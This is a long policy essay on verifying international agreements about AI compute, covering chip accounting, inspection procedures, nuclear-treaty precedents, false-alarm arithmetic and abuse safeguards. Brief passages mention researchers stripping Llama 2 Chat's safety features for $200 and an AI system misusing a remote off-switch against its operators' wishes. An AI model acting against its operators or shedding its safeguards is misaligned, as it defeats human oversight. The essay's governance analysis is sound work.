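One of its targets is to estimate computing work from power readings to within 10%. That would be a good start, but it would be too coarse for the largest sites. If readings at a site with 100,000 chips were consistently 10% too low, the work of 10,000 chips could go unnoticed, and that many chips are enough for the slower run in the first worked example.

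Lucid Computing acknowledges that nobody knows how to extend the system from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the system cannot detect chips the owner never declared. It also cites Amodo's assessment of the wider field, which says that work on the algorithms has progressed well but that securing the checking facilities and installing taps are not on track. According to Amodo, nobody had begun red teaming the systems that repeat computations.

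### A request from the companies' own staff

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could make systems more capable faster than people learn to understand or control them. Companies and countries may then need to slow down, but competition discourages any of them from doing so alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this work. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

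The signatories are asking for an option to slow down, not a pause, and they disagree about whether anyone should use it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped the rules would not become excessive, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

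These doubts are a weak argument against the research, because a government can pay for a tool without deciding to use it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they still recommend speeding up the development of verification technology now.

Another reason to start early is that poor monitoring tools limit which policies are possible. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut data centres down, because nobody could confirm what the machines were doing. Reliable tools would let those data centres keep serving customers. The author claims no expertise, but the point follows from the ratings above.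 An inspector can already confirm that a building has no power, but not that 100,000 running chips aren't being used for training.

The closest thing to a government response is the White House pledge of September 2026. A summary of its terms in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety* (thezvi) lists voluntary commitments, internal controls and layers of internal and external review. None of these is a research programme or commits the government to the international effort that the employees requested.

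### What seismologists achieved before a treaty

Governments have previously paid for verification research ahead of an agreement. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and proposed a worldwide network of about 170 land stations to detect nuclear tests. American underground explosions that autumn showed that small tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought.

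The United States responded in 1959 with Project Vela, run by the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. One part developed satellites to detect nuclear explosions in space and the atmosphere. Another part, Vela Uniform, paid for research on underground tests and helped to equip about 120 seismic stations in some 60 countries with identical instruments. Researchers around the world could use the records. They learned to tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing the waves that travel along the surface with those that travel through the Earth's interior. When the interior waves are equally strong, an explosion usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake.

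The science did not lead to a complete test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a seismologist. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. Inspections also offered opportunities for spying. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

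Research on detecting nuclear tests continued even though no treaty banned all of them. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from many countries designed a system for sharing data. They had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, so they could work while the diplomats were deadlocked. They tried out the system in large international exercises in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. The negotiators who completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 could therefore build on a tested design. The treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is operating and is planned to have more than 330 facilities.

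The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with distrust more directly. American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they had not ratified it. They agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

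AI researchers could copy each of these steps by using common instruments, sharing data openly, forming a technical group that meets even while governments disagree, and running a joint trial. In the trial, American and Chinese engineers could each install taps on a small cluster in the other's country and try to detect an undeclared job. The clusters would run only models that both sides had already published, so neither would have to reveal secrets.

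The comparison has limits. An explosion sends waves through the ground that a station in another country can record. Treaty inspectors could also use neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with the same first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). A forbidden computation leaves no such trace outside the building, so the inspecting party needs equipment on the owner's premises, where the owner can interfere with it.

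The ground also changes little over decades, and seismologists had 33 years between the partial nuclear test ban and the full one to improve their methods. AI chips and training methods change every year or two, so a research body has to retest its monitoring tools continually. This makes a permanent red team more useful than a single competition.

Daley argues that every increase in assurance may expose valuable secrets, and that better AI analysis will let an inspecting party infer more from the same data. A sensor that both sides accept as harmless today might reveal a company's methods in a few years.

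Nuclear agreements also depended partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. AI may offer no similar balance. A country that expects a small lead to become permanent would lose by giving its rival any warning, so it may refuse monitoring no matter how accurate the instruments are.

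## Checking compliance between countries

A sensor that both sides trust is useless until a government lets foreign inspectors bring it into a data centre. National agencies can enter buildings only on their own territory, but a single computing job can involve several countries. For example, an American company may design the chips and a Taiwanese company may make them, while a Singaporean firm owns them and runs them in a Malaysian data centre for a customer in Beijing. All five governments could keep accurate records of their own part and still not know what the chips did.

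### Why national reports are not enough

If three countries each require owners to register sites with more than 5,000 AI chips, a developer can rent 4,000 chips in each country and control 12,000 without appearing on any register. At the speed in the first worked example, those chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 240 days, provided that moving data between the sites added little time. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford, assumes that this delay will become minimal, so rules will have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but a monitoring scheme that fails under it would not last long.

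Allies could close this gap by combining their registers. Rivals have a harder problem, because the government that files the report may be breaking the agreement. A Chinese regulator that found a secret military training run would be unlikely to tell Washington, and Beijing has the same reason to doubt assurances from the US Commerce Department. Satellites and spies help to catch false declarations, but Harack and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot reliably show one state the details of the computations inside another, so the inspected state has to cooperate.

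### Transparency against security

Cooperating with inspectors is risky for a state because an inspector who comes to count warheads also sees how the base guards them. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and find that its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much inspectors learn beyond the agreed fact, and how much the other side's spies already know. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection system, in part because inspectors would have had to see the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies.

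Inspectors need to know where AI chips are to count them, but if an army depends on those chips, an enemy could use their locations to choose what to bomb or hack. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments keep AI data centres away from military sites, so that visits reveal less. For the armed forces' own chips, they propose research on data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors would examine and fit with monitoring equipment before the owner moved them to a secret place. This would keep the location secret but rule out surprise visits, so the monitoring equipment would have to be very hard to tamper with.

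Their other proposal is a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, a version of the checking facility described earlier. Harack and colleagues think monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to design and install. That estimate looks optimistic compared with Amodo's more recent assessment of the field.

### Proving that something is absent

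It is much harder for a state to show that it has no secret AI model than to show that it has a powerful one, which it can do by using the model. No single observation can rule out a secret model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, faced a similar problem in Iraq. Its inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, but they discovered a large undeclared weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency's members then wrote the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

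Harack and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the difficulty. Inspectors can start from declarations, which make specific claims that they can test. They can search separately for things the state left out. And they can use the fact that the supply of chips is finite, so that every chip they account for leaves fewer for secret work. The last method resembles a bank reconciliation. For an imaginary country it might give these figures:

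- chips delivered to the country: 1,000,000
- chips exported again: 50,000
- chips destroyed, with proof: 20,000
- chips found at declared sites: 920,000
- chips unexplained: 10,000

The 10,000 unexplained chips are only 1% of the total, but they are enough for the slower run in the first worked example. Some will have failed or been misplaced in a warehouse. Inspectors would still have to find out what happened to the missing chips, because careless storekeeping and a hidden data centre could produce the same shortfall.

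The method also needs a reliable count of the chips a country has bought or made. For a country that imports its chips, the manufacturers' sales records provide this. China makes some of its own, so foreign inspectors would also need access to its chip factories. Harack and colleagues admit that secret production would make the count misleading. However, a country that puts most of its engineers and money into declared factories has less of both left for hidden ones.

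In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret facilities. They point out that a few manufacturers are easier to monitor than every warehouse in a large country. They add that export controls help because keeping the chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that have to take part.

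### Three ways to organise the checks

Most proposals use one of three arrangements or combine them.

| | Two powers check each other | Club of chip-supplying states | Universal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China | Countries that make chips or chip-making tools, and buyers that accept their terms | Any state that joins |
| Organs | A joint commission and a technical team on each side | A committee of members and a shared chip registry | A conference of all members, a smaller council and a permanent staff of inspectors |
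| Inspection rights | An equal number of visits to each other's declared sites | Visits to buyers, as a condition of supply | Routine visits to every member, and special visits on suspicion |
| Sanctions | Suspending or leaving the agreement | Ending the supply of chips | Loss of membership rights, referral to the UN Security Council |
| Main weakness | Leaves out data centres in other countries | Has little hold over a country that makes its own chips | Slow to create, and the Security Council cannot punish a country with a veto |

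Nuclear arms control shows how countries that distrust each other can check each other's compliance. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year, and a joint commission handled disputes. Equal quotas are simple and give each side a reason to treat the other's inspectors reasonably. But inspections also depend on relations between the two countries. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

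The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for exporting nuclear equipment, is the existing body most like a chip club. It has no inspectors of its own, and its members generally require buyers to accept IAEA inspections. A chip club modelled on it would therefore have to create an inspectorate or use an existing one. However, a club could include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but cannot join UN bodies. The IAEA has also set a precedent for inspections without membership, since it inspects nuclear facilities in Taiwan under agreements from before Taiwan lost its seat at the agency.

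*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines a club with a universal agency. It describes four institutions, each of which makes the next easier to build.

1. National regulators require risk assessments before the largest training runs, reports on the use of big data centres and, later, approval before release.
2. An International AI Agency harmonises these national systems and monitors them. Like the IAEA, it would also spread the benefits of the technology. It would grow out of the network of national safety institutes and try out data-centre inspections only in its last phase.
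3. A Secure Chips Agreement lets states import the most advanced chips only if the agency has certified their regulation. It begins with a unique number for every chip and a registry, then adds random audits.
4. A partnership of the United States, its allies and companies gradually takes over the largest training runs, at a few heavily guarded facilities. It would seek agreements with adversaries at the end.

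The plan depends on countries wanting access to chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The threat of losing supply should therefore matter to Malaysia or Brazil. It matters much less to China, which already faces export controls and has its own manufacturers. To make the offer attractive to China, the United States would have to promise chips that it now withholds. The allied partnership may also make the agency harder to establish, since China could reasonably see a joint American project to build the most advanced AI as an attempt to win the race. Belfield acknowledges that the scenarios become much less relevant if progress stops depending on ever larger training runs, or if distributed training advances.

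*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that can stop large training runs. The system would need technical limits inside the chips, a way to trace chips and their users, and legal controls through export rules, production quotas and licences. For each of these, the paper separates setting the rule, enforcing it and checking compliance afterwards, much as a tax system has a tax code, payroll deductions and audits. An expert panel would revise the compute limit, lowering it when developers reached the same abilities with less compute.

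The separation is useful because an agreement can easily end up with a limit and no audit. But the button depends mostly on hardware that does not exist yet, as the group acknowledges. Engineers also cannot settle who gets to change the limit, and Washington and Beijing would both want that power. A government that lets a device inside its chips enforce a limit has to accept that somebody else may decide when the limit changes.

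The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has gone furthest in writing treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which its staff published in November 2025, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and restrict research that would make dangerous systems easier to build. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. A technical body would track chips, inspect the facilities and verify what the chips do. Members could take "protective actions", from sanctions to sabotage or the destruction of hardware, against a state that endangers the coalition.

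The cluster limit is deliberately far stricter than BIS's 758 H100s, so that a small cluster outside the system could not do much harm on its own. At 40% utilisation and the 8-bit rate, 16 H100s would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But 16 H100s fit in two servers, which many universities and hospitals could own. Moving all these servers would be a huge task, and the threat of force could start the kind of conflict the treaty is meant to prevent. Its drafters concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, so for now the text is most useful as a list of the powers a strict ban would require.

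### An inspection, step by step

Suppose two rival states agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and each may inspect the other up to 18 times a year, as under New START.

The host state declares its 180 AI data centres, listing the number and type of chips at each and the serial number of every chip. It also files digital fingerprints of the large jobs each site has run, so it cannot later change its account to fit what the inspectors find.

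**Choice of site.** The inspecting state picks most sites at random and keeps a few visits for places it suspects. With 18 visits a year among 180 sites, a single cheating site has a 10% chance of being visited in any year and about a 41% chance over five years. If the host cheats at ten sites, inspectors have about a two-in-three chance of visiting at least one of them within a year. A day before each visit, the host learns which site was chosen, and from then on no equipment may leave the building, a freeze similar to the one in New START.

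**Chip count.** The inspectors draw random samples from both the declaration and the racks, as a national inspectorate would. Scher and Thiergart note that states could start such counts immediately if they had access to the sites, and that inspectors could leave security cameras so that chips do not disappear after the visit.

Under **managed access**, the host shields everything that the inspectors do not need. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules that allow a host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Most of this would work in a data centre, but logging off the computers would not, because the inspectors are there to examine them, so the two states need narrower rules.

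| Inspectors need to confirm | The host wants to protect | A rule that serves both |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are there and match the list | Cooling design, layout and customers' names | The host covers labels and walls, and the inspectors read only the numbers they picked |
| A declared job really ran | Code, training data and the finished model | A jointly guarded facility reruns random pieces and reports only whether the results match |
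| No hidden cable joins the site to another | The design of the network | The inspectors trace a random sample of cables from end to end |
| The total work fits the declared jobs | When particular customers are busy | The host provides monthly totals, several weeks late |

The method in the last line of the table, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, leaves the most room for cheating. The host proves how it used most of its chip-hours, leaving too few unexplained for a forbidden run. A site with 50,000 H100s has 36 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the host accounts for 97% of them, about 1.1 million remain unexplained. At the 8-bit rate and 40% utilisation, those hours could supply about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

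That is below the agreed limit of 10²⁵, but if the gap continued, the total would exceed it in just over three months, so the inspectors have to add up the gaps across visits and sites. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limit of 10²⁴, the host would have to account for about 99% of the hours in the first month alone. A treaty with a lower limit therefore needs more intrusive inspections.

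Making some chips unsuitable for large training runs would ease the accounting. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still run a model that answers customers' questions, which needs little outside traffic, but it could not efficiently share a training run with other groups. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code.

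**Report.** Before leaving, the team gives the host a list of what it counted and which requests the host refused. It sends a draft report soon afterwards. The report should give a margin of error for every number and keep to facts, such as "we could not find 40 of 300 chips". The joint commission decides whether that amounts to a violation.

**Challenge by the inspected state.** The host may respond that the chips were under repair, that a sensor was badly calibrated or that an inspector went beyond the agreed mandate. It should have a fixed time to reply, perhaps ten days, and the right to attach its reply to the report. If the dispute is about a measurement, a second team with members from a third country can repeat it. The host should not be able to stop the report from going to the other party, because a state with something to hide would block it.

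Special visits to undeclared places need their own rule, and existing treaties handle them differently. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a "challenge inspection" goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the nuclear-test-ban treaty, an inspection would go ahead only if 30 of the 51 council members voted for it. The chemical weapons rule suits chips better, because a host could empty a room of servers while diplomats gathered 30 votes. A treaty between two powers has no council to vote, but a small yearly quota of special visits that the host cannot refuse would serve the same purpose.

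### What existing inspectorates can teach

Three international bodies already have the staff and legal frameworks for this kind of work: the IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the commission preparing for the nuclear-test-ban treaty (CTBTO). The figures are approximate and mostly from 2024.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 2,500, including about 280 inspectors | Over €400 million, of which about €160 million is for nuclear verification | About 3,000 verification visits a year |
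| OPCW | 500 | €85 million | 241 industrial sites in 2019, fewer a year since the pandemic |
| CTBTO | 280 | $130 million | None except in exercises, because the treaty is not in force |

An international body for inspecting data centres would find it harder to recruit staff than to fund visits, because it would need the same engineers that national agencies are already struggling to recruit. The IAEA's verification budget comes to roughly €53,000 per visit. At that rate, visiting each of 1,000 data centres twice a year would cost about €107 million a year, or around the price of 4,000 H100s.

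Several existing inspection practices could be applied to chips with little change. The IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material and investigates what is missing, as in the chip balance above. It leaves cameras and seals in place between visits, and under the Additional Protocol it can demand access at 24 hours' notice. The OPCW inspects private chemical plants as well as government sites, so it has long experience of handling commercial secrets. In all these bodies, technical staff establish the facts and a council of governments decides how to respond.

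Nuclear inspectors rely on physical evidence that AI computing does not provide. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and can find particles of enriched uranium long after the work has ended, but a deleted training run leaves no such residue. Fuel for a power station also differs measurably from material for a bomb, while the same chip can train a forbidden model and then serve a permitted one. Nuclear inspections are also slow compared with AI training. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of weapon-ready material within about a month, while the largest AI site could pass the EU's compute threshold in a small part of a day.

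The IAEA is a weaker political model for AI than its popularity suggests. Its main task is to confirm that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer, and the IAEA does not count their warheads. With AI, the United States and China most need inspecting, so New START is a closer model for the central problem.

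The OPCW is a partial exception, because the United States and Russia both let its inspectors watch the destruction of their declared chemical weapons, though both countries had already decided to give those weapons up. Congress also reserved the president's right to refuse a challenge inspection on national-security grounds, and no member has requested one in nearly 30 years. Challenge inspections may still deter some cheating, but it would be unwise to design a chip treaty around them.

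Inspectors also cannot force their way in. In 1993 the IAEA found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration and asked to see two more sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb 13 years later. The inspectors did their job well by warning other governments, but what happened next depended on those governments.

### Where diplomacy stands

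AI has risen quickly on the diplomatic agenda. None of the initiatives of the past year provides for checking compute.

| Initiative | Backing in early December 2026 | Nearest thing to a compute check |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica declaration, December 2025 | The United States and partner countries | Cooperation on secure supply chains, including chips |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 32 states and the European Commission | A possible institution to "enable verification" |
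| US-China dialogue and incident channel, 25 September | Both governments | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November | 17 states and ten developers | Outside testing of models |
| UN risk-management framework, 23 November | A proposal by the Secretary-General | Independent checks on advanced models |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | A British proposal for the G20 in 2027 | Independent checks on how developers manage risk |

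*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, is the call that comes closest to an inspectorate. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports. But the thresholds concern what models can do, and the text is not binding. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

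At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that he wants independent examination of advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents, but it found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, has said the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres leaves office this month, so his successor will have to take up the framework.

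Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to sign a Manchester Compact in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails, including that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Experts could hardly do that without asking how much compute a developer had used, but the text does not mention chips or data centres. A common rule for counting compute would fit naturally into the proposals for international standards that Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish before the G20 meets in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham has acknowledged the world cannot wait for the 2027 summit.

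President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call, and AI developers have signed it. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in November, but the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Testing a finished model does not reveal a training run that its owner never disclosed.

The United States launched Pax Silica with Japan, South Korea, Britain and other partners to secure their supply of everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips, and to keep sensitive technology away from rivals. It creates no registry or right of inspection, but its members include several of the countries that a chip club would need. If they wanted to form one, they could start by agreeing on a single format for chip serial numbers and export records.

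The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the two governments. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date and that it remains unclear which incidents the channel covers and what each side must tell the other. Officials could use the channel to ask about an unexplained data centre, but nothing obliges the other side to answer. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two presidents also agreed at their November meeting in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That agreement is very hard to verify because, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*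 reports, no written statement mentions it.

### Whether an agency is attainable

The simplest argument against an international inspectorate is that the American president does not want one. Donald Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports. Before his September summit with Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi called for keeping AI under human control, but that falls far short of agreeing to let American engineers into Chinese data centres.

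Even under a different president, a treaty would need a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, which rejected the nuclear-test-ban treaty in 1999, with opponents arguing that nobody could verify it. Harack and colleagues give a pessimistic reading of history in which states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. On that reading, states could give up biological weapons because they still had nuclear ones.

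Some people who want more regulation also object that a world agreement would be too slow. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil-rights group, argues that negotiations would take years while the companies carried on. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws, with prison or fines in the billions for those responsible, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right that enforcing existing laws should come first. But enforcing European law would not reveal what a Chinese military data centre was doing, so it cannot replace an agreement between rivals.

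Those who think an agreement possible reply that governments' positions can change quickly. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections for most of the Cold War, then accepted them in 1987 in a treaty that abolished a class of missiles. Harack and colleagues credit new methods of verifying missiles with helping to make that agreement possible, and they expect new verification methods to do the same for AI. They estimate that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Interest is growing. Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, quotes Gill as saying that 135 countries mentioned AI at the General Assembly this September, against about 50 the year before. But mentioning AI in a speech does not commit a country to anything, and the missile treaty also needed a Soviet leader who wanted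 to cut military spending.

Useful checking can begin without a universal agency. The United States already requires foreign data centres to answer questions about their customers before they can receive chips. Its allies could ask to share that information and help collect it, and they might ask for some view of American sites in return. Trump could accept this arrangement without giving a UN body any authority over American companies. It would cover Southeast Asia and the Gulf much better than China.

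With China, the realistic first step is the joint trial outlined earlier, on two small clusters. It needs no treaty or Senate vote and could be proposed in the new dialogue. If the two governments refuse even this, a larger agreement is not feasible. If they accept, their engineers will learn how many chip-hours go unexplained at a data centre that follows the rules, which negotiators need to know before they can set any limit.

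## Acting on uncertain findings, preventing abuse and updating the rules

Some chip-hours will go unexplained even at a data centre that follows every rule, so a monitoring body has to act on evidence that may have an innocent explanation. When violations are rare, most of its alerts will be false alarms, even if its tests are good.

### A worked example of false alarms

In a hypothetical example, an agency monitors 10,000 customers of compute providers, 10 of whom are breaking the rules. Its test catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of the other customers.

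- Violators flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9.
- Honest customers flagged: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200.
- Alerts: 9 + 200 = 209, of which about 4% are real.
- Work at 40 hours per alert: 209 × 40 = 8,360 hours, or about five analysts for a year.

Running the test every month would take nearly 60 analysts if each month's errors affected different customers. Engineers should work on false alarms first, because lowering the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would remove 180 false alerts, while catching all ten violators would add only one real alert. Ansari reports that the software that recognises training by its power and network use is 95% accurate. If it were wrong about 5% of honest customers, it would produce about 500 false alerts here.

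A quick second check can rule out many of the false alerts. Suppose it takes four hours per alert, catches 90% of the violators it examines and wrongly flags 5% of the honest customers. It would reduce the 209 alerts to about 18 cases, eight of them real violations. The total work would fall to about 1,560 hours, less than one analyst's year, but the second check would miss one violator that the first had flagged. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A provider's job log can correct a misleading power reading, but a second analysis of the same reading will probably repeat the error.

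### From an alert to a penalty

Baker and colleagues list five ways a state can respond to ambiguous evidence about another state, from mildest to most severe. The inspecting party can ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission like those in arms control. It can then sample more chips, jobs and employees at the suspicious site, which also gives the owner a reason to keep good records. If doubts remain, it can use more intrusive methods. A test that normally returns only "yes" or "no" could return more detail, and more people could examine the declarations, starting with the owner's staff. The last two options are a precautionary pause and a partial penalty.

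A domestic agency can adapt this list by tying each power to a level of evidence.

| Evidence | Example | What the agency may do | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unexplained signal | Power use is too high for the declared chips | Ask the company to explain | An analyst |
| Two independent signals | The provider's bills also exceed the declared work | Demand records, inspect the site and sample more often | The case manager |
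| A documented violation | Inspectors find undeclared chips | Impose a fine or corrective order after a hearing | An official who did not run the investigation |
| Strong evidence of serious and imminent harm | A prohibited training run is nearly complete | Pause that job for 72 hours | Two senior officials, and a judge for any extension |

At the hearing, the company should see the evidence, including the test's known error rate, and be able to bring its own expert. If some of the evidence is secret, a lawyer with a security clearance can examine it on the company's behalf.

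A pause before the hearing needs a stricter standard because it can be costly. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping the 20,000 chips in the cold-store case for three days would cost about $2.9 million. If the pause were certain to prevent the harm, the harm would have to exceed about $67 million to justify pausing after a single alert, when the chance that the customer is guilty is 4%. After the second check, the chance is about 45% and the threshold falls to $6.4 million. The order should lapse automatically, and the agency should compensate a company that it stopped by mistake. Compensation may make officials hesitate, but without it the company would bear the whole cost of their error.

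Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter a cheat who commits many ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one. This might work between states, which can suspend part of a benefit, but a court is unlikely to accept a reduced fine for an offence that has been only partly proved. To counter the same tactic, the agency can add up a company's unexplained chip-hours over time and fine it for failing to keep records or cooperate, which is easier to prove.

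### How the system itself could cause harm

A body with these powers could harm the companies and people it monitors, even if its officials mean well. Each safeguard against such harm also makes monitoring less effective in some way.

| Danger | Safeguard | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A spy steals the agency's data and learns what a rival model took to build | Leave detailed logs with the company and delete them quickly | Investigators may lack old records when a suspicion arises later |
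| An inspector passes trade secrets to a competitor or another country | Use confidential analysis that returns only the agreed fact | The tools are immature, and a company may struggle to challenge a bare "no" |
| A government uses the system to watch journalists or opponents | Cover only large-scale use, and require a warrant to read prompts | Small but dangerous projects escape |
| Large firms shape rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow | Publish meetings with companies and give small developers and consumers a formal voice | Rules take longer to write |
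| Someone abuses a power to switch chips off | Require several parties to approve | One party may block an urgent order |

The first safeguard appears to conflict with the minimum record-keeping period recommended earlier, but the agency can resolve this by treating totals and contents differently. Providers could keep bills and chip-hours for years, but keep training data and users' prompts for only a few days unless a check finds a discrepancy. Baker and colleagues also suggest exempting small data owners from storage and letting large ones keep their own records. They estimate that storing usage data would add roughly 0.01% to the cost of running a model, so the main objection to storage is privacy.

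Limiting which chips and projects the rules cover protects the most people from abuse. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of advanced chips made in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Baker and colleagues would cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The US remote-access threshold of 758 H100s is already well below that scale.

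Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would start a large job only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures. Some nuclear weapons have similar locks, which more than one authorised person must open. But if every party must sign, any one of them can block all large AI projects, and people with good intentions have often used vetoes to block useful things. Requiring any two of three signatures would reduce this problem. A remote off-switch could also be misused by hackers or by an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. A domestic agency does not need such a switch for ordinary cases, because it can order a provider to suspend an account.

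### The case against compute monitoring

Critics such as Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard object to the whole approach as well as its details. People have been able to write and run programs without asking permission, and that freedom helped the digital economy grow to about a tenth of US output. A threshold that covers a few giant companies today may cover thousands of ordinary ones as computing becomes cheaper. By then the government will have a registry, inspectors and a habit of asking what people compute, and it may find other uses for them. The largest companies can best afford compliance, so they may be happy for the rules to stay.

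An agency that monitors compute may also watch the wrong projects. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins with superhuman accuracy, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Researchers removed the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat using one graphics processor and $200. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is neither stable nor consistent. If so, an agency could account for every large cluster and still miss a model that causes a disaster.

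Determined people can evade the rules by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or combining weaker ones. Restrictions also encourage China to build a supply chain without American companies. Washington would then permanently lose influence over a growing share of the world's chips in return for temporary benefits.

Supporters reply that a high threshold exempts ordinary computing. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, far more than a consumer or university laboratory could pay. Monitoring could still spread to other purposes, so a statute should let the agency adjust the threshold but require the legislature to vote on any change of purpose.

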